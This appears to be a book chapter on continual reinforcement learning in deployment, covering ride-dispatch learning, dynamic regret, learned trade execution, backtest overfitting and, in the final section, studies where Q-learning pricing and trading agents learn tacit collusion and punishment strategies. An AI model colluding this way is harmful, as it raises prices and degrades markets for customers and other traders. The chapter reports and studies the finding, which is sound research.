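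Lyft's design limits the damage a bad update can do, because learning changes only the weights in the assignment problem. A bad update can lead to the wrong driver being chosen, but it can't assign one driver to two separate riders at once. Even so, an early version recommended a significant number of poor matches because it ignored some complications of the real market.

A learning program can also worsen a problem in its data. Suppose a fault stops the program from recording fares in one district. Drivers there appear to earn nothing, so the district's value falls and the program favours trips to other places. After engineers repair the fault, the district has few drivers to make the trips that would correct its value. The navigation program had the same problem after it stopped driving route A.

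Companies have some defences against this. DiDi's program learns from a running average of fares, so a brief promotion affects the learned values less. Uber compares its predictions with what drivers earned, and its matching system automatically relies less on the learned values when they become inaccurate.

Neural networks have two further problems. The first is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what the network learned from old data. A dispatch network that trained all summer might lose what it had learned about snowy evenings. The second is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn over long training, so it might also adapt slowly when winter returned.

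Behdin and colleagues treat these as problems with particular learning methods. The problems don't affect whether an environment calls for continual learning, but an engineer still has to deploy one of those methods. Lyft's simpler values should avoid most of these problems. Their time bands help keep Monday mornings separate from Saturday nights, and a fixed learning rate corrects the same fraction of an error however long the program has run.

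Gazi and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent learns during a deployment, and people then analyse the data and revise the algorithm before the next one. This gives people a regular chance to find bad updates, although the agent can still make them between reviews.

### Dynamic regret

Researchers measure how well a learner keeps up with a changing world by its dynamic regret. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, define it over $T$ episodes as

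$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[V_t^{*}(s_t) - V_t^{\pi}(s_t)\bigr]$$

Here $s_t$ is the starting state of episode $t$, $V_t^{*}$ is the best expected reward available under that episode's conditions, and $V_t^{\pi}$ is the expected reward of the agent's policy. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent's average loss per episode, relative to the best available reward, approaches zero.

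Gerogiannis and colleagues prove a limit for environments that change abruptly $N$ times. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, every algorithm has some environment in which its regret is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{S A H^3 N T}$$

The average loss per episode is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{N/T}$. With ten changes, this factor is 0.1 after 1,000 episodes and 0.01 after 100,000. But if the environment changes every 100 episodes, $N$ grows along with $T$ and the factor stays at 0.1 however long the agent learns.

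Gradual change leads to a similar result. Suppose the average fare in a district drifts by one cent per trip, and single fares vary around the average with a standard deviation of $10. A program that averages the last $W$ fares has an error of roughly

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{W}} + \frac{0.01\,W}{2}$$

The first term comes from chance and the second from using old fares. A longer memory reduces the first but increases the second. The best choice is 100 trips, which leaves an error of about $1.50. If the average drifts eight times as fast, the best memory is 25 trips and the error is $3.

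If $B$ is the total change over $T$ trips, the accumulated error with the best memory grows as $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Known bounds on dynamic regret under gradual change have the same form. The average error shrinks as $T$ grows if the total change is limited, but not if the world changes by a constant amount at every step, because $B$ and the accumulated error are then both proportional to $T$.

In an extreme case, a coin toss decides each morning which of two routes is blocked, and a driver finds out only after choosing. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so any policy picks the blocked route half the time.

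Learning can still help without a guarantee. In the fare example, if the drift continued in one direction, a frozen estimate would be off by $10 after 1,000 trips, while the learning program's estimate would be within about $1.50. A program that detected a steady trend could do even better by extrapolating it. The guarantee fails because the limits cover the worst case, in which changes may be unpredictable.

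### Detecting a change and starting again

An agent can also look for evidence of a change and relearn only when it finds some. DARLING, Gerogiannis and colleagues' proposed method, does this with any suitable learning algorithm. At regular intervals it runs a probing episode, in which it chooses actions at random and uses the results only to check for changes. It records the rewards and next states that followed each action in each state, and tests whether their averages have shifted. If they have, it erases the learner's experience and starts again.

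The random actions serve the same purpose as the navigation program's occasional trips on the route that looks worse. If changes are far enough apart and the probes can reach the affected states, DARLING's regret matches the theoretical limit apart from logarithmic factors. It doesn't require an estimate of the number of changes in advance.

These guarantees need careful reading. Gerogiannis and colleagues report an error in the proof for MASTER, previously the leading method that needed no such advance knowledge. They also calculate its detector would need at least 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> episodes before it could trigger, even in their simplest experiments. If each match counted as an episode, a company making 500 million matches a year would wait about 29 billion years.

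DARLING avoids this by testing rewards and transitions directly, but it has practical drawbacks. A dispatch company could perhaps tolerate an occasional random match, but a car can't steer at random in traffic to find out whether the road has changed. Erasing everything after a detected change would also discard experience that is still valid. A car could still use a change detector to decide when to slow down or ask for help.

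### Where mistakes are cheap

A poor match usually delays somebody by a few minutes. The dispatch program solves a new assignment problem within seconds, and the match's effect on where drivers are fades within a few hours. The company can turn off the learned values if they cause trouble, and Lyft turned them off repeatedly during its experiment. Azagirre and colleagues say that live reinforcement learning remains mostly limited to games, simulations or "relatively low-risk applications".

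Small errors can still add up for drivers. The program maximises total earnings, so it could keep giving worse trips to drivers in one district without lowering its score. A company would have to measure that separately.

A driving mistake can kill someone, and the most serious mistakes are too rare to learn from quickly. At 500 million matches a year, a dispatch error that occurs once in 1,000 matches happens 500,000 times. A driving policy that was corrected only after fatal crashes would improve very slowly, and people would die in the meantime. It makes more sense to freeze the policy between releases, and to train and test each new version before it controls a car.

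Variable speed limits are an intermediate case. The frozen policy on Interstate 24 could in principle keep learning, because its safety guards restrict what the signs can show and radar provides most of the data needed to calculate its reward. But the reward measures how well the limits fit the traffic, while the limits are meant to prevent crashes, which take months to count, so the policy could keep improving its score without making the road safer.

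Driverless taxis can combine a frozen driving policy with dispatch that keeps learning. Uber already uses values it retrains weekly to decide which riders its driverless cars collect and where the cars wait. A wrong value may leave a car waiting too long on a quiet street, but it doesn't affect the software that steers and brakes.

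## Selling a large order in a market that reacts

A pension fund that wants to sell 100,000 shares in one company can rarely sell them all at the current price, because too few buyers are offering it. The fund's broker has to decide how to split the order, when to send each part and what price to ask. This task, called trade execution, suits reinforcement learning better than choosing which shares to own, because the goal is precise, the deadline is minutes or hours away, and every sale has a measurable result. But each sale can lower the price of the shares the fund still holds, and other traders can profit if they work out that someone is selling a large order.

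### What an order book shows and hides

Most stock exchanges match trades through a limit order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order sets no price and trades immediately with the best offers available. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept. The spread is the gap between the bid and the ask, and the mid-price is the point halfway between them.

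*Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, 2006) gives an example from NVIDIA's order book. Sellers were asking $27.22 for 713 shares and $27.27 for another 1,640. A trader who orders 2,500 shares at up to $27.27 gets all 2,353, at an average price 3.5 cents above the lowest ask. The order for the remaining 147 shares stays in the book as the new bid. Market impact is this change in price caused by one's own trading, and a large seller pushes the price down in the same way.

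The order book does not show every order. An iceberg order displays only a small part of its size, and private venues called dark pools display nothing. Kearns and Nevmyvaka, in *Machine Learning for Market Microstructure and High Frequency Trading* (2013), explain that if a trader asks a dark pool for 1,000 shares and gets 500, exactly 500 were available, but if the trader gets all 1,000, there may have been many more. A program that recorded 1,000 as the total would underestimate the best pools and then send them too little volume to correct the estimate. Visible orders can also disappear. Kearns and Nevmyvaka estimate that traders cancel more than 90% of the orders they place.

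The usual measure of execution cost is implementation shortfall. For a seller, it is the value of the whole order at the starting price minus the money actually received. If $X$ is the number of shares, $S_0$ the starting price, and $n_k$ the number sold in part $k$ at price $\tilde S_k$, then

$$\text{shortfall} = X S_0 - \sum_k n_k \tilde S_k$$

The shortfall includes the seller's market impact and any price changes that would have happened anyway. A seller who waits too long in a falling market therefore has a large shortfall even if the sales barely move the price.

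### Selling quickly or selling slowly

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) sets out the standard model for selling a large order. It separates temporary impact, which lowers the price of one sale and then disappears, from permanent impact, which lowers the price for the rest of the order.

Suppose the impact is only temporary, and a sale of $n$ shares lowers its own price by $n/100{,}000$ dollars. If the fund sells all 100,000 shares at once, each brings in $1 less, so the impact costs $100,000. If it sells them in ten parts of 10,000, each share brings in 10 cents less, and the total cost is $10,000.

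Selling slowly exposes the fund to price changes. If the price moves up or down with a standard deviation of $0.20 per interval, the 90,000 shares left after the first sale gain or lose about $18,000 before the second. The 80,000 left after the second sale gain or lose about $16,000, and so on. If the movements are independent, their variances add up:

$$0.20 \times \sqrt{90{,}000^2 + 80{,}000^2 + \dots + 10{,}000^2} \approx \$33{,}800$$

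The uncertainty is more than three times the impact cost. The table shows how the trade-off changes with the number of equal parts if the interval between sales stays the same.

| Number of equal parts | Impact cost | Standard deviation of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 | $20,000 | $21,900 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $33,800 |
| 20 | $5,000 | $49,700 |

Selling in equal parts costs the least on average for a given number of sales, but a cautious seller can do better by selling more at the start. Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule that minimises the expected cost plus $\lambda$ times its variance, where $\lambda$ measures the seller's aversion to risk. With ten intervals and $\lambda$ set to 0.00001 per dollar, the best schedule starts at about 18,900 shares and falls gradually to 5,600 in the last interval. The impact cost rises to $11,900, but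 the standard deviation of the cost falls by more than a fifth, to $26,500.

In this model, the seller can work out the whole schedule before trading begins. New prices give no reason to change it, because price movements are independent and the impact formula is known and fixed. Almgren and Chriss recognise that real markets are less regular and recommend the schedule as a benchmark for more responsive strategies. They also say that the seller needs a new schedule if an unexpected event changes how prices move.

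### Learning to sell from recorded orders

A learned policy can respond to the order book as it changes. Nevmyvaka and colleagues ran what they describe as the first large-scale study of reinforcement learning for trade execution. They had 18 months of order records for Amazon, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, accurate to the millisecond, and trained policies on 12 months and tested them on the other six. Each policy had to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares within two or eight minutes.

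The state always includes the time left and the number of shares left, and it can also include market features such as the spread. At each decision point, the agent cancels its previous order and chooses a price for a new limit order covering all the remaining shares. The reward is the money from any sales. When time runs out, the agent has to sell whatever is left at the best available prices, even if they are poor.

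Training works backwards from the deadline. The final action is compulsory, so its cost is easy to calculate from the records. The algorithm then tries every possible price at the decision point before the deadline and adds the cost of finishing from there. It repeats this for each earlier decision. The estimated cost $c(x,a)$ of action $a$ in state $x$ is an average over the $n$ earlier trials and the new one:

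$$c(x,a) \leftarrow \frac{n}{n+1}\,c(x,a) + \frac{1}{n+1}\Bigl[c_{\text{now}}(x,a) + \min_{p}\, c(y,p)\Bigr]$$

Here $c_{\text{now}}$ is the immediate cost and $y$ is the next state. The formula applies the Bellman equation's reasoning to costs. It gives every recorded episode equal weight, as the navigation program does when it averages old trips.

The researchers also assumed during training that the agent's trades leave the market's features unchanged. Training then needs much less data, because the algorithm can use one recorded moment to calculate the best action with 10,000 shares left, with 5,000 left, one minute before the deadline or at the deadline.

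The comparison strategy, submit-and-leave, places a single limit order at a well-chosen price and sells any remaining shares at the deadline. Learned policies that used only the remaining time and number of shares had 27% to 35% lower costs than submit-and-leave. They set high prices when there was plenty of time and lower ones as the deadline approached. Adding the spread, the cost of selling immediately and the recent direction of trading as inputs cut costs by a further 13% on average.

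Nevmyvaka and colleagues put the overall improvement at "50% or more". Combining the average gains gives about 44% at most, so the larger figure probably describes the more favourable cases. The comparison was also with a simple strategy, submit-and-leave, which never reacts to the market. Kearns and Nevmyvaka later explained that they had avoided a comparison with brokers' best algorithms because extensive hand-tuning would have obscured the benefit of learning. The study therefore shows that learning improves on a simple rule, but not that it beats good professional practice.

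One result shows why a useful prediction may not improve a policy. The imbalance between the number of shares at the bid and at the ask predicted the cost of trading, but adding it to the state reduced costs by only 0.13%, because the best price to ask was the same whether the imbalance was high or low.

### The missing reactions

The assumption that made training efficient also left out part of the cost of trading, because the order book returned to its recorded state after each simulated trade. Nevmyvaka and colleagues partly corrected this in their tests by not restoring the shares that the policies had traded, and the policies still did well. But the other traders' orders came from the records, so those orders did not respond to the policies' trades.

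Suppose the records show a bid of $50.00 for 1,000 shares at the start of every minute for ten minutes. A policy tested on these records can sell 10,000 shares at $50.00 each and appear to have no effect on the price. If real buyers noticed the regular sales and lowered their bids by 2 cents after each one, the tenth sale would be at $49.82 and the policy would receive $900 less in total. More years of records would not reveal this cost, because the policy was not trading in any of them. Tests of driving policies against recorded drivers have the same limitation.

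*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) distinguishes two causes of market impact. Direct impact comes from using up the best offers in the book, and a simulator can calculate it from records. Indirect impact comes from other traders changing their behaviour in response. Either kind can be temporary or permanent.

Even an order that has not traded can have indirect impact. Suppose buyers are bidding for 100 lots (the unit of trading here) and sellers are offering 100. If an agent adds a limit order to sell 60, there are 160 lots for sale against bids for 100. Other traders may take this as a sign that the price will fall, and sell first.

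Cheridito and Weiss measured this effect in a simulated market where about 100 lots change hands in 150 seconds. Some traders act randomly, while others respond to the imbalance between buy and sell orders. A limit order to sell 60 lots lowered the price much more when the market included the responsive traders. But after a large market order used up the best bids, the responsive traders helped the price recover more strongly than it did in a market of random traders alone.

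Ignoring other traders' reactions may do little harm when the order is a few hundred shares in a heavily traded company. The error should grow with the size of the order, so records are least reliable for large orders, where good execution is worth the most.

### Order books that respond

One way to include the market's reactions is to replace the recorded order book with a model of how orders arrive. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to train an agent that buys shares. At each price, the rates at which traders add, cancel and fill orders depend on how many shares are already waiting. When the best offers run out, the price can move, and new orders then arrive around the new price.

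In the simulation, if the agent buys every share at the lowest ask, the price jumps and then tends to fall back. If it buys only half of them, the price does not move at first but tends to drift upwards afterwards. A formula that makes impact proportional to order size, like the one in the worked example, cannot reproduce this behaviour.

The agent had ten minutes to buy its shares and made a decision every 25 seconds. Espana and colleagues compared versions of the agent with a strategy that buys equal amounts at regular intervals, using 20,000 test episodes.

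| Strategy | Information about the market | Choices at each step | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts | None | Fixed amount | 0.365 |
| Learned | Ask price | Buy none or all of the shares at the ask | 0.386 |
| Learned | Ask price and number of shares there | None or all | 0.325 |
| Learned | As above, plus number of shares at the bid | None or all | 0.290 |
| Learned | Same as previous row | None, half or all | 0.259 |

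The best version reduced the average shortfall by 29%, but the version with the least information did worse than buying in equal parts. More information helped because the agent could wait for an unusually large offer and take advantage of it. The best agent also beat the benchmarks by up to 27% when the researchers changed how prices respond to trades.

These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can exploit the model, but weaker evidence that it can do the same in real markets. The model's settings came from one French company's shares between 2010 and 2012. Its simulated traders respond only to the current queue of orders and cannot remember earlier purchases, so they cannot work out that the same buyer keeps returning. Being recognized in this way may be what a large buyer most needs to avoid.

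### Simulated traders with strategies

Another kind of simulator gives each trader its own strategy. In *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator*, Hafsi and Vittori (2024) trained an agent in ABIDES, a simulator in which market impact results from the traders' behaviour instead of a formula. The standard market had 1,000 traders who acted randomly, 102 who traded on an estimate of the share's underlying value and 12 who followed recent price trends. It also had market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell. The agent had 30 minutes to buy 20,000 shares and could act every second.

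The agent's average shortfall was smaller than that of buying in equal parts in all five market conditions tested, but the difference was not statistically significant when there were only six trend-followers. In an earlier study with the same simulator, an agent learned to buy in equal parts and gained nothing.

Buying in equal parts was evidently a weak benchmark in this simulator, so the comparison with it is less impressive than it seems. Hafsi and Vittori also tested a "passive" strategy that learns nothing, does nothing 60% of the time, and otherwise buys a random amount. Its average shortfall was smaller in every market condition than that of buying in equal parts.

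With 2,000 random traders, the learned policy bought its shares for less than the starting price on average, although a buyer of 20,000 shares would normally expect to push the price up. This suggests that the agent learned to predict patterns in the simulated prices, and real prices may not follow the same patterns. Real markets may also contain other learning programs, which could change their behaviour in response to the agent.

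### Impact that fades gradually

A third approach keeps a simple formula for impact but lets the effect of each trade fade over time. Micheli and Monod (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Optimal Execution Strategies*, use a model in which the price at time $t$ is

$$P_t = P_t^0 + \sum_{t_k < t} G(t - t_k)\,\xi_k$$

Here $P_t^0$ is the price without the agent's trades, $\xi_k$ is the size of trade $k$ (negative for a sale), and $G$ describes how a trade's effect fades. The current price and the number of shares left no longer form a complete state. They don't show whether the agent's own recent sales pushed the price down to, say, $49.90, in which case the price should recover. Micheli and Monod therefore include the agent's past trades in the state, just as an agent that controls a delayed traffic signal can include its pending actions.

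With this kind of impact, selling in equal parts is no longer cheapest on average. Suppose ten sales are evenly spaced and each one's effect on the price shrinks to 37% of its previous size over every interval. The best schedule sells 14.2% of the shares at the start, 14.2% at the end and 9.0% at each time between. The first sale can be larger because no earlier sale has lowered the price, and the last can be larger because there are no later sales for it to affect. If impact fades half as fast, the first and last sales should rise to 19.4% each.

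Micheli and Monod's agent came close to the known best schedule after 30,000 practice orders. Over another 100,000 orders, they gradually changed how fast impact faded while the agent continued to learn. Its results stayed close to the best possible.

The experiment shows that continued learning can track a changing market, but under very favourable conditions. The simulated price hardly moved except when the agent traded, so the agent could easily recognise its own impact. In the fund's example, by contrast, random price changes were much larger than the impact cost. The agent also needed 30,000 practice orders, which would take a broker handling ten similar orders every trading day about 12 years.

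### When the market changes

A market's behaviour can change far faster than in that experiment. Traders call a period of fairly stable behaviour a regime. News about a company can start a new regime within minutes, and in a crash the usual buyers may stop buying.

Suppose the fund plans its schedule for price movements of $0.20 per interval, but they double to $0.40 before the first sale. The standard deviation of the cautious schedule, which sells 18,900 shares first, rises from $26,500 to $52,900. With the same aversion to risk, the fund should instead sell about 32,800 shares first. This raises the impact cost from $11,900 to $19,700 but reduces the standard deviation to $36,200.

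A learned policy can make this adjustment only if its inputs reveal the change and its training included similar conditions. Nevmyvaka and colleagues published their paper shortly before the financial crisis began, so they could not test how their policies would handle it. Adding older records gives an agent more market conditions to learn from, but those records also include trading by people and programs that have since changed their methods.

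The policy itself can also cause the change. Economists call a general version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who described it in 1976. He argued that relationships estimated from past data may break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their decisions in response. For example, inflation may accompany low unemployment for years, but the relationship can disappear once workers and firms expect the government to exploit it. Similarly, buyers who bid $50.00 every minute may stop once somebody sells to them every minute.

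### The best of many worthless strategies

Backtesting means running a trading strategy on past data to see how it would have performed. Even if other traders never reacted, choosing the best of many backtests would exaggerate a strategy's value.

Suppose a company tests strategies that have no skill, so their true average return is zero. Their yearly returns have a standard deviation of 10%. Over a five-year backtest, the average yearly return of one strategy has a standard error of $10\%/\sqrt{5}$, or about 4.5%. If the strategies' results are independent and normally distributed, the best one will look like this on average:

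| Strategies tested | Best average yearly return in the backtest | Expected return afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 0% |
| 100 | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 14.5% | 0% |

If the company tests 100 worthless strategies separately at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to work is 99.4%. Reinforcement learning makes it easy to run many tests without keeping count, because each time a developer changes the reward, the network size, the learning rate or the random seed, the result is another strategy to test.

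Testing the chosen strategy on new data gives a fair estimate of its value in those conditions, as long as the developer does not use the result to pick another version. A stricter significance test also helps but needs more data. A strategy that really earned 5% a year, with the same 10% variation, would typically need about 11 years to pass an ordinary test. After a standard correction for 100 attempts, it would need about 43 years, and few trading opportunities are likely to last that long.

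Simulators largely solve this problem because they can produce unlimited new test data. Espana and colleagues used 20,000 test episodes, so the standard error of the best agent's average shortfall is only 0.004, and luck cannot explain its advantage of 0.106 over selling in equal parts. But simulated episodes cannot show whether real traders behave like the simulated ones, so a careful developer needs both simulations and real trading.

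### Banks' systems and live contests

Banks do use programs that have learned how to execute orders, but they reveal little about the results. JPMorgan told the Financial Times in 2017 that it was using a program called LOXM to carry out clients' share orders in Europe. It said the program had learned from billions of real and simulated trades and performed better than the bank's existing methods. In 2020 the Canadian bank RBC introduced Aiden, which it says uses deep reinforcement learning to adapt to market conditions. Aiden's first version aimed to match or beat the average market price over the trading period, weighted by the number of shares traded.

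These are company claims about commercial products. Neither bank appears to have published a randomized comparison with a well-tuned conventional algorithm, with the number of orders, the margin of error and results in unusual markets. It is also unclear how much each system keeps learning while it trades and how often fixed limits override it. Kearns and Nevmyvaka wrote in 2013 that machine learning was already common in trading but that companies usually kept their work private. Companies have reason to, since competitors could copy a method or trade against it.

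A proper comparison would take many orders. Suppose a new policy reduced the fund's $10,000 impact cost by 10%, while random price movements still gave the cost of each order a standard deviation of $33,800. The $1,000 saving would equal two standard errors only after about 9,100 orders under each policy, or more if orders on the same day had similar results. A large broker may well handle that many, and could assign orders to the two policies at random, although sales of the same share would have to be far enough apart in time not to affect each other.

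Contests between language models provide more public evidence, but they test a different skill. In October 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six leading models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 of real money. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%, while the other four had lost about 30% to 63%. Each model had only one account and could trade with borrowed money, which magnifies both gains and losses. The winner may therefore be another example of a strategy that came out best of several by luck.

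LiveTradeBench, an academic test from the same year, evaluated 21 language models over 50 days. Models that scored well in general comparisons of chatbots did not necessarily trade well. The test was broader than Alpha Arena, but 50 days is still too short to include many market regimes.

In both contests, the models had to decide what to buy and sell. Accounts of $10,000 are also too small to have much effect on the price of a major cryptocurrency, so good results would not show that a model could sell 100,000 shares without driving down the price.

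## Trading algorithms that learn to avoid competing

The execution programs in the previous section learned alone, against records, formulas or simulated crowds. In a real market, several firms may run learning programs at once, and each program learns from prices that the others are moving. In simulations, such programs often earn profits above the competitive level, although nobody told them to cooperate and they exchange no messages. This is called tacit collusion. Economists studied it first in shop pricing and then in trading, and they still disagree about how much of the extra profit comes from collusion and how much from bad learning.

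### Why a second learner removes the guarantee

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table with an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$. After each step, the program updates one entry, using the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

In a fixed Markov decision process, the table converges to the correct values under certain conditions, chiefly that the program keeps trying every action in every state. A second learner breaks the assumption that the process is fixed. If the second program takes action $b$ with probability $\pi_t(b \mid s)$, the first one faces the transition probabilities

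$$P_t(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_t(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

The rules $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ stay the same while $P_t$ changes, as when KataGo met a new opponent. Here $P_t$ keeps changing for as long as the second program learns, and the first program's learning causes the same problem for the second.

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each charges either the competitive price of 1.47 or the monopoly price of 1.92. The table gives their profits per 1,000 potential customers, with firm A's first.

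| | B charges 1.47 | B charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.47** | 223, 223 | 368, 118 |
| **A charges 1.92** | 118, 368 | 337, 337 |

Early in training B picks prices at random, so A earns about 296 on average by charging 1.47 and 228 by charging 1.92, and learns to charge 1.47. If B later settles into copying A's last price, A would earn 337 per period by always charging 1.92 and only 223 by always charging 1.47. A's estimates were right when it formed them, but they would then favour the wrong price.

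Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that there is no guarantee that several Q-learners will settle on stable strategies, or that each will find the best reply to the others. Researchers have to run the programs to find out.

### Two firms that learn to charge more

Calvano and colleagues ran that check on a pricing game with the same costs and demand as the example. Each program could choose among 15 prices and observed both firms' prices from the previous period, so its table had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each of 225 states. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions. A session ended once both programs' preferred prices had stayed the same in every state for 100,000 periods.

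The researchers measured the outcome with a profit index:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit, $\pi_N$ the profit at the competitive Nash equilibrium and $\pi_M$ the monopoly profit. In the example, an average profit of 320 gives an index of 0.85. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and far above the competitive one. The effect weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial.

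High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that never learned that undercutting is profitable would also charge them. Calvano and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, under which firms collude only if they reward high prices and punish departures from them. To test for this, they forced one trained program to undercut for a single period, then let it follow its own policy again.

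Starting from 1.92, the most profitable price cut in the example is to about 1.66, which raises the firm's profit by 74, or 22%, as long as the rival stays at 1.92. If both firms then charge 1.47 for just one period, the firm that cut loses 114, more than it gained. The trained programs behaved in roughly this way. The rival responded with its own cut, the punishment lasted a limited time, and both prices gradually climbed back. Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and found a profit index of 0.86, with the rival's cut 1.3 times as large as the original one.

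### Informed traders and a noisy price

A shop can see when a competitor cuts its price, but traders usually can't see one another's orders. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines whether learning programs can collude anyway. It is a working paper, and the *American Economic Review* invited a revision in July 2025.

Their market extends a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each round, a few informed traders learn something about the value of an asset and decide how much of it to buy or sell. Noise traders add random orders. A market maker sees the total and sets the price, so large orders move the price. The asset then pays out, and the next round begins with a new one.

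Suppose two informed traders know that an asset is worth $1 more than everyone else expects. Each 1,000 shares of net buying raises the price by 47 cents, and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The figures below follow from Tran and Yu's benchmarks for this kind of market and are averages over the noise traders' orders.

| | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
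| Competition | 707 each | 67 cents | $236 each |
| Cartel | 530 each | 50 cents | $265 each |
| One trader breaks the cartel | 795 and 530 | 62.5 cents | $298 and $199 |

The cartel earns 12.5% more than the competitors do. The price is also less informative under the cartel, because it reflects only half of the good news instead of two-thirds.

A trader who breaks the cartel gains $33 in that round. Two rounds of ordinary competition afterwards would cost that trader about $59, so punishment would deter cheating if the other trader could detect the extra buying. But the other trader sees only the price, which the extra buying raises by 12.5 cents, and noise alone moves the price by 47 cents in a typical round.

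Less noise doesn't solve this in Kyle's original model, because the market maker would make the price more sensitive to orders and the informed traders would shrink their orders to match. Noise would still move the price by 47 cents. Dou and colleagues add investors who ignore news and trade against the current price, along with a market maker who dislikes holding a large inventory. The price then depends less on how the market maker interprets the orders. If the noise fell to 100 shares and the price's sensitivity stayed the same, noise would move the price by about 5 cents, and an extra 12.5 cents would usually stand out.

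### Punishment without knowing the rival

In such quiet markets, Dou and colleagues' Q-learners learn what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They trade with restraint while prices respond moderately to news, and aggressively after prices respond strongly. Each program observes only the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value, and receives no information about its rivals.

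At first, all the programs trade largely at random, and large orders earn the most. As random trading fades, every program places large orders. These now earn only the competitive profit, so their estimated values fall. Occasional experiments then reveal that small orders do better after a moderate price move. Small orders also produce moderate price moves, so the same state recurs and the pattern strengthens. After a strong price move, large orders still have the higher estimated value, so all the programs return to them for a while, which works as a punishment for any program that placed a large order.

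### The mistake that benefits both traders

When noise is high, or when few investors trade against the price, the price reveals too little for the trigger strategy to work. The programs still earn more than competitive profits across a wide range of such markets because they wrongly give up on large orders. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, and they attribute the resulting collusion to "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" behind the trigger strategy.

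Suppose a rival is trading with restraint. A small order earns either $90 or $110, depending on the noise. A large order earns either −$20 or $240, a wider range because the noise affects the price of more shares. Each result is equally likely, so the large order averages $110 against $100 for the small one. The program starts with these averages as its estimates. It chooses whichever order has the higher estimate, then moves that estimate 20% of the way towards the new result.

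If the program's first large order earns −$20, its estimate for large orders falls from 110 to 84. It then switches to small orders, whose estimate always stays between 90 and 110. The estimate for large orders stays at 84, because only another large order could correct it. If the first large order earns $240 instead, the estimate rises to 136, but the program keeps placing large orders, and later results correct the overestimate. Four bad results in a row are enough to end the large orders, whatever the estimate, and such a run takes 30 trades on average to appear.

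A random experiment may lead the program back to the large order, but the program will soon drop it again, and Q-learners usually reduce their experiments towards zero. When both programs make this mistake, each gains because the other places smaller orders.

Tran and Yu found this second route in their own simulations. Their trading programs moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, but when the researchers forced one to trade more aggressively, the other never reacted and the change was profitable. Programs that valued only the current round, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less. The bias disappeared when the researchers also updated the values of orders the program had not placed, using what each would have earned.

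The evidence for the first route is weaker. In Tran and Yu's low-noise market, the rival responded to a deviation, but not strongly enough to make the deviation unprofitable.

### Two sellers of the same share

Two funds selling the same share also have a reason to compete. Each sale lowers the price for both, so each fund wants to sell first. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, Lillo and Macrì (2026, first circulated in 2024) trained two neural-network programs in this situation. The programs' costs were lower than in the Nash equilibrium and close to those of two sellers who cooperate by selling in equal parts.

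*Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) investigates the cause. In the paper's main setup, each program has ten periods to sell 100 shares at a starting price of 10. Under the competitive schedule, each sells about 19 shares in the first period and 4 in the last, with a shortfall of about 13.7. If they all sell in equal parts instead, each seller's shortfall falls to 13.0, a saving of only about 5%.

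Programs that had to fix their whole schedule in advance learned the competitive schedule, and programs that observed the current price, the time and their remaining shares learned approximately the same one. Redesigning the network to give more weight to the current price made no lasting difference. Costs below the competitive level became much more frequent and persistent only when the programs could use the recent history of prices and their own trades. This makes sense if punishment is involved, because a program needs a record of what happened to tell whether the other seller has started selling faster.

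The same paper shows how easily the choice of benchmark can mislead. In a second version of the market, programs with fixed schedules appeared to cooperate because their costs were below the Nash level. But their schedules almost exactly matched the competitive schedule of the first version. Koulouris and Campajola think the programs could not learn enough about the pricing rule to tell the two versions apart.

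In October 2026 the same researchers added the missing deviation test in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026). They trained ten pairs of programs with memory, and all ten had costs below the competitive level. They then trained a new program against the pairs' average schedule to find a profitable deviation. Finally, they forced one member of each original pair to make the new program's first trade.

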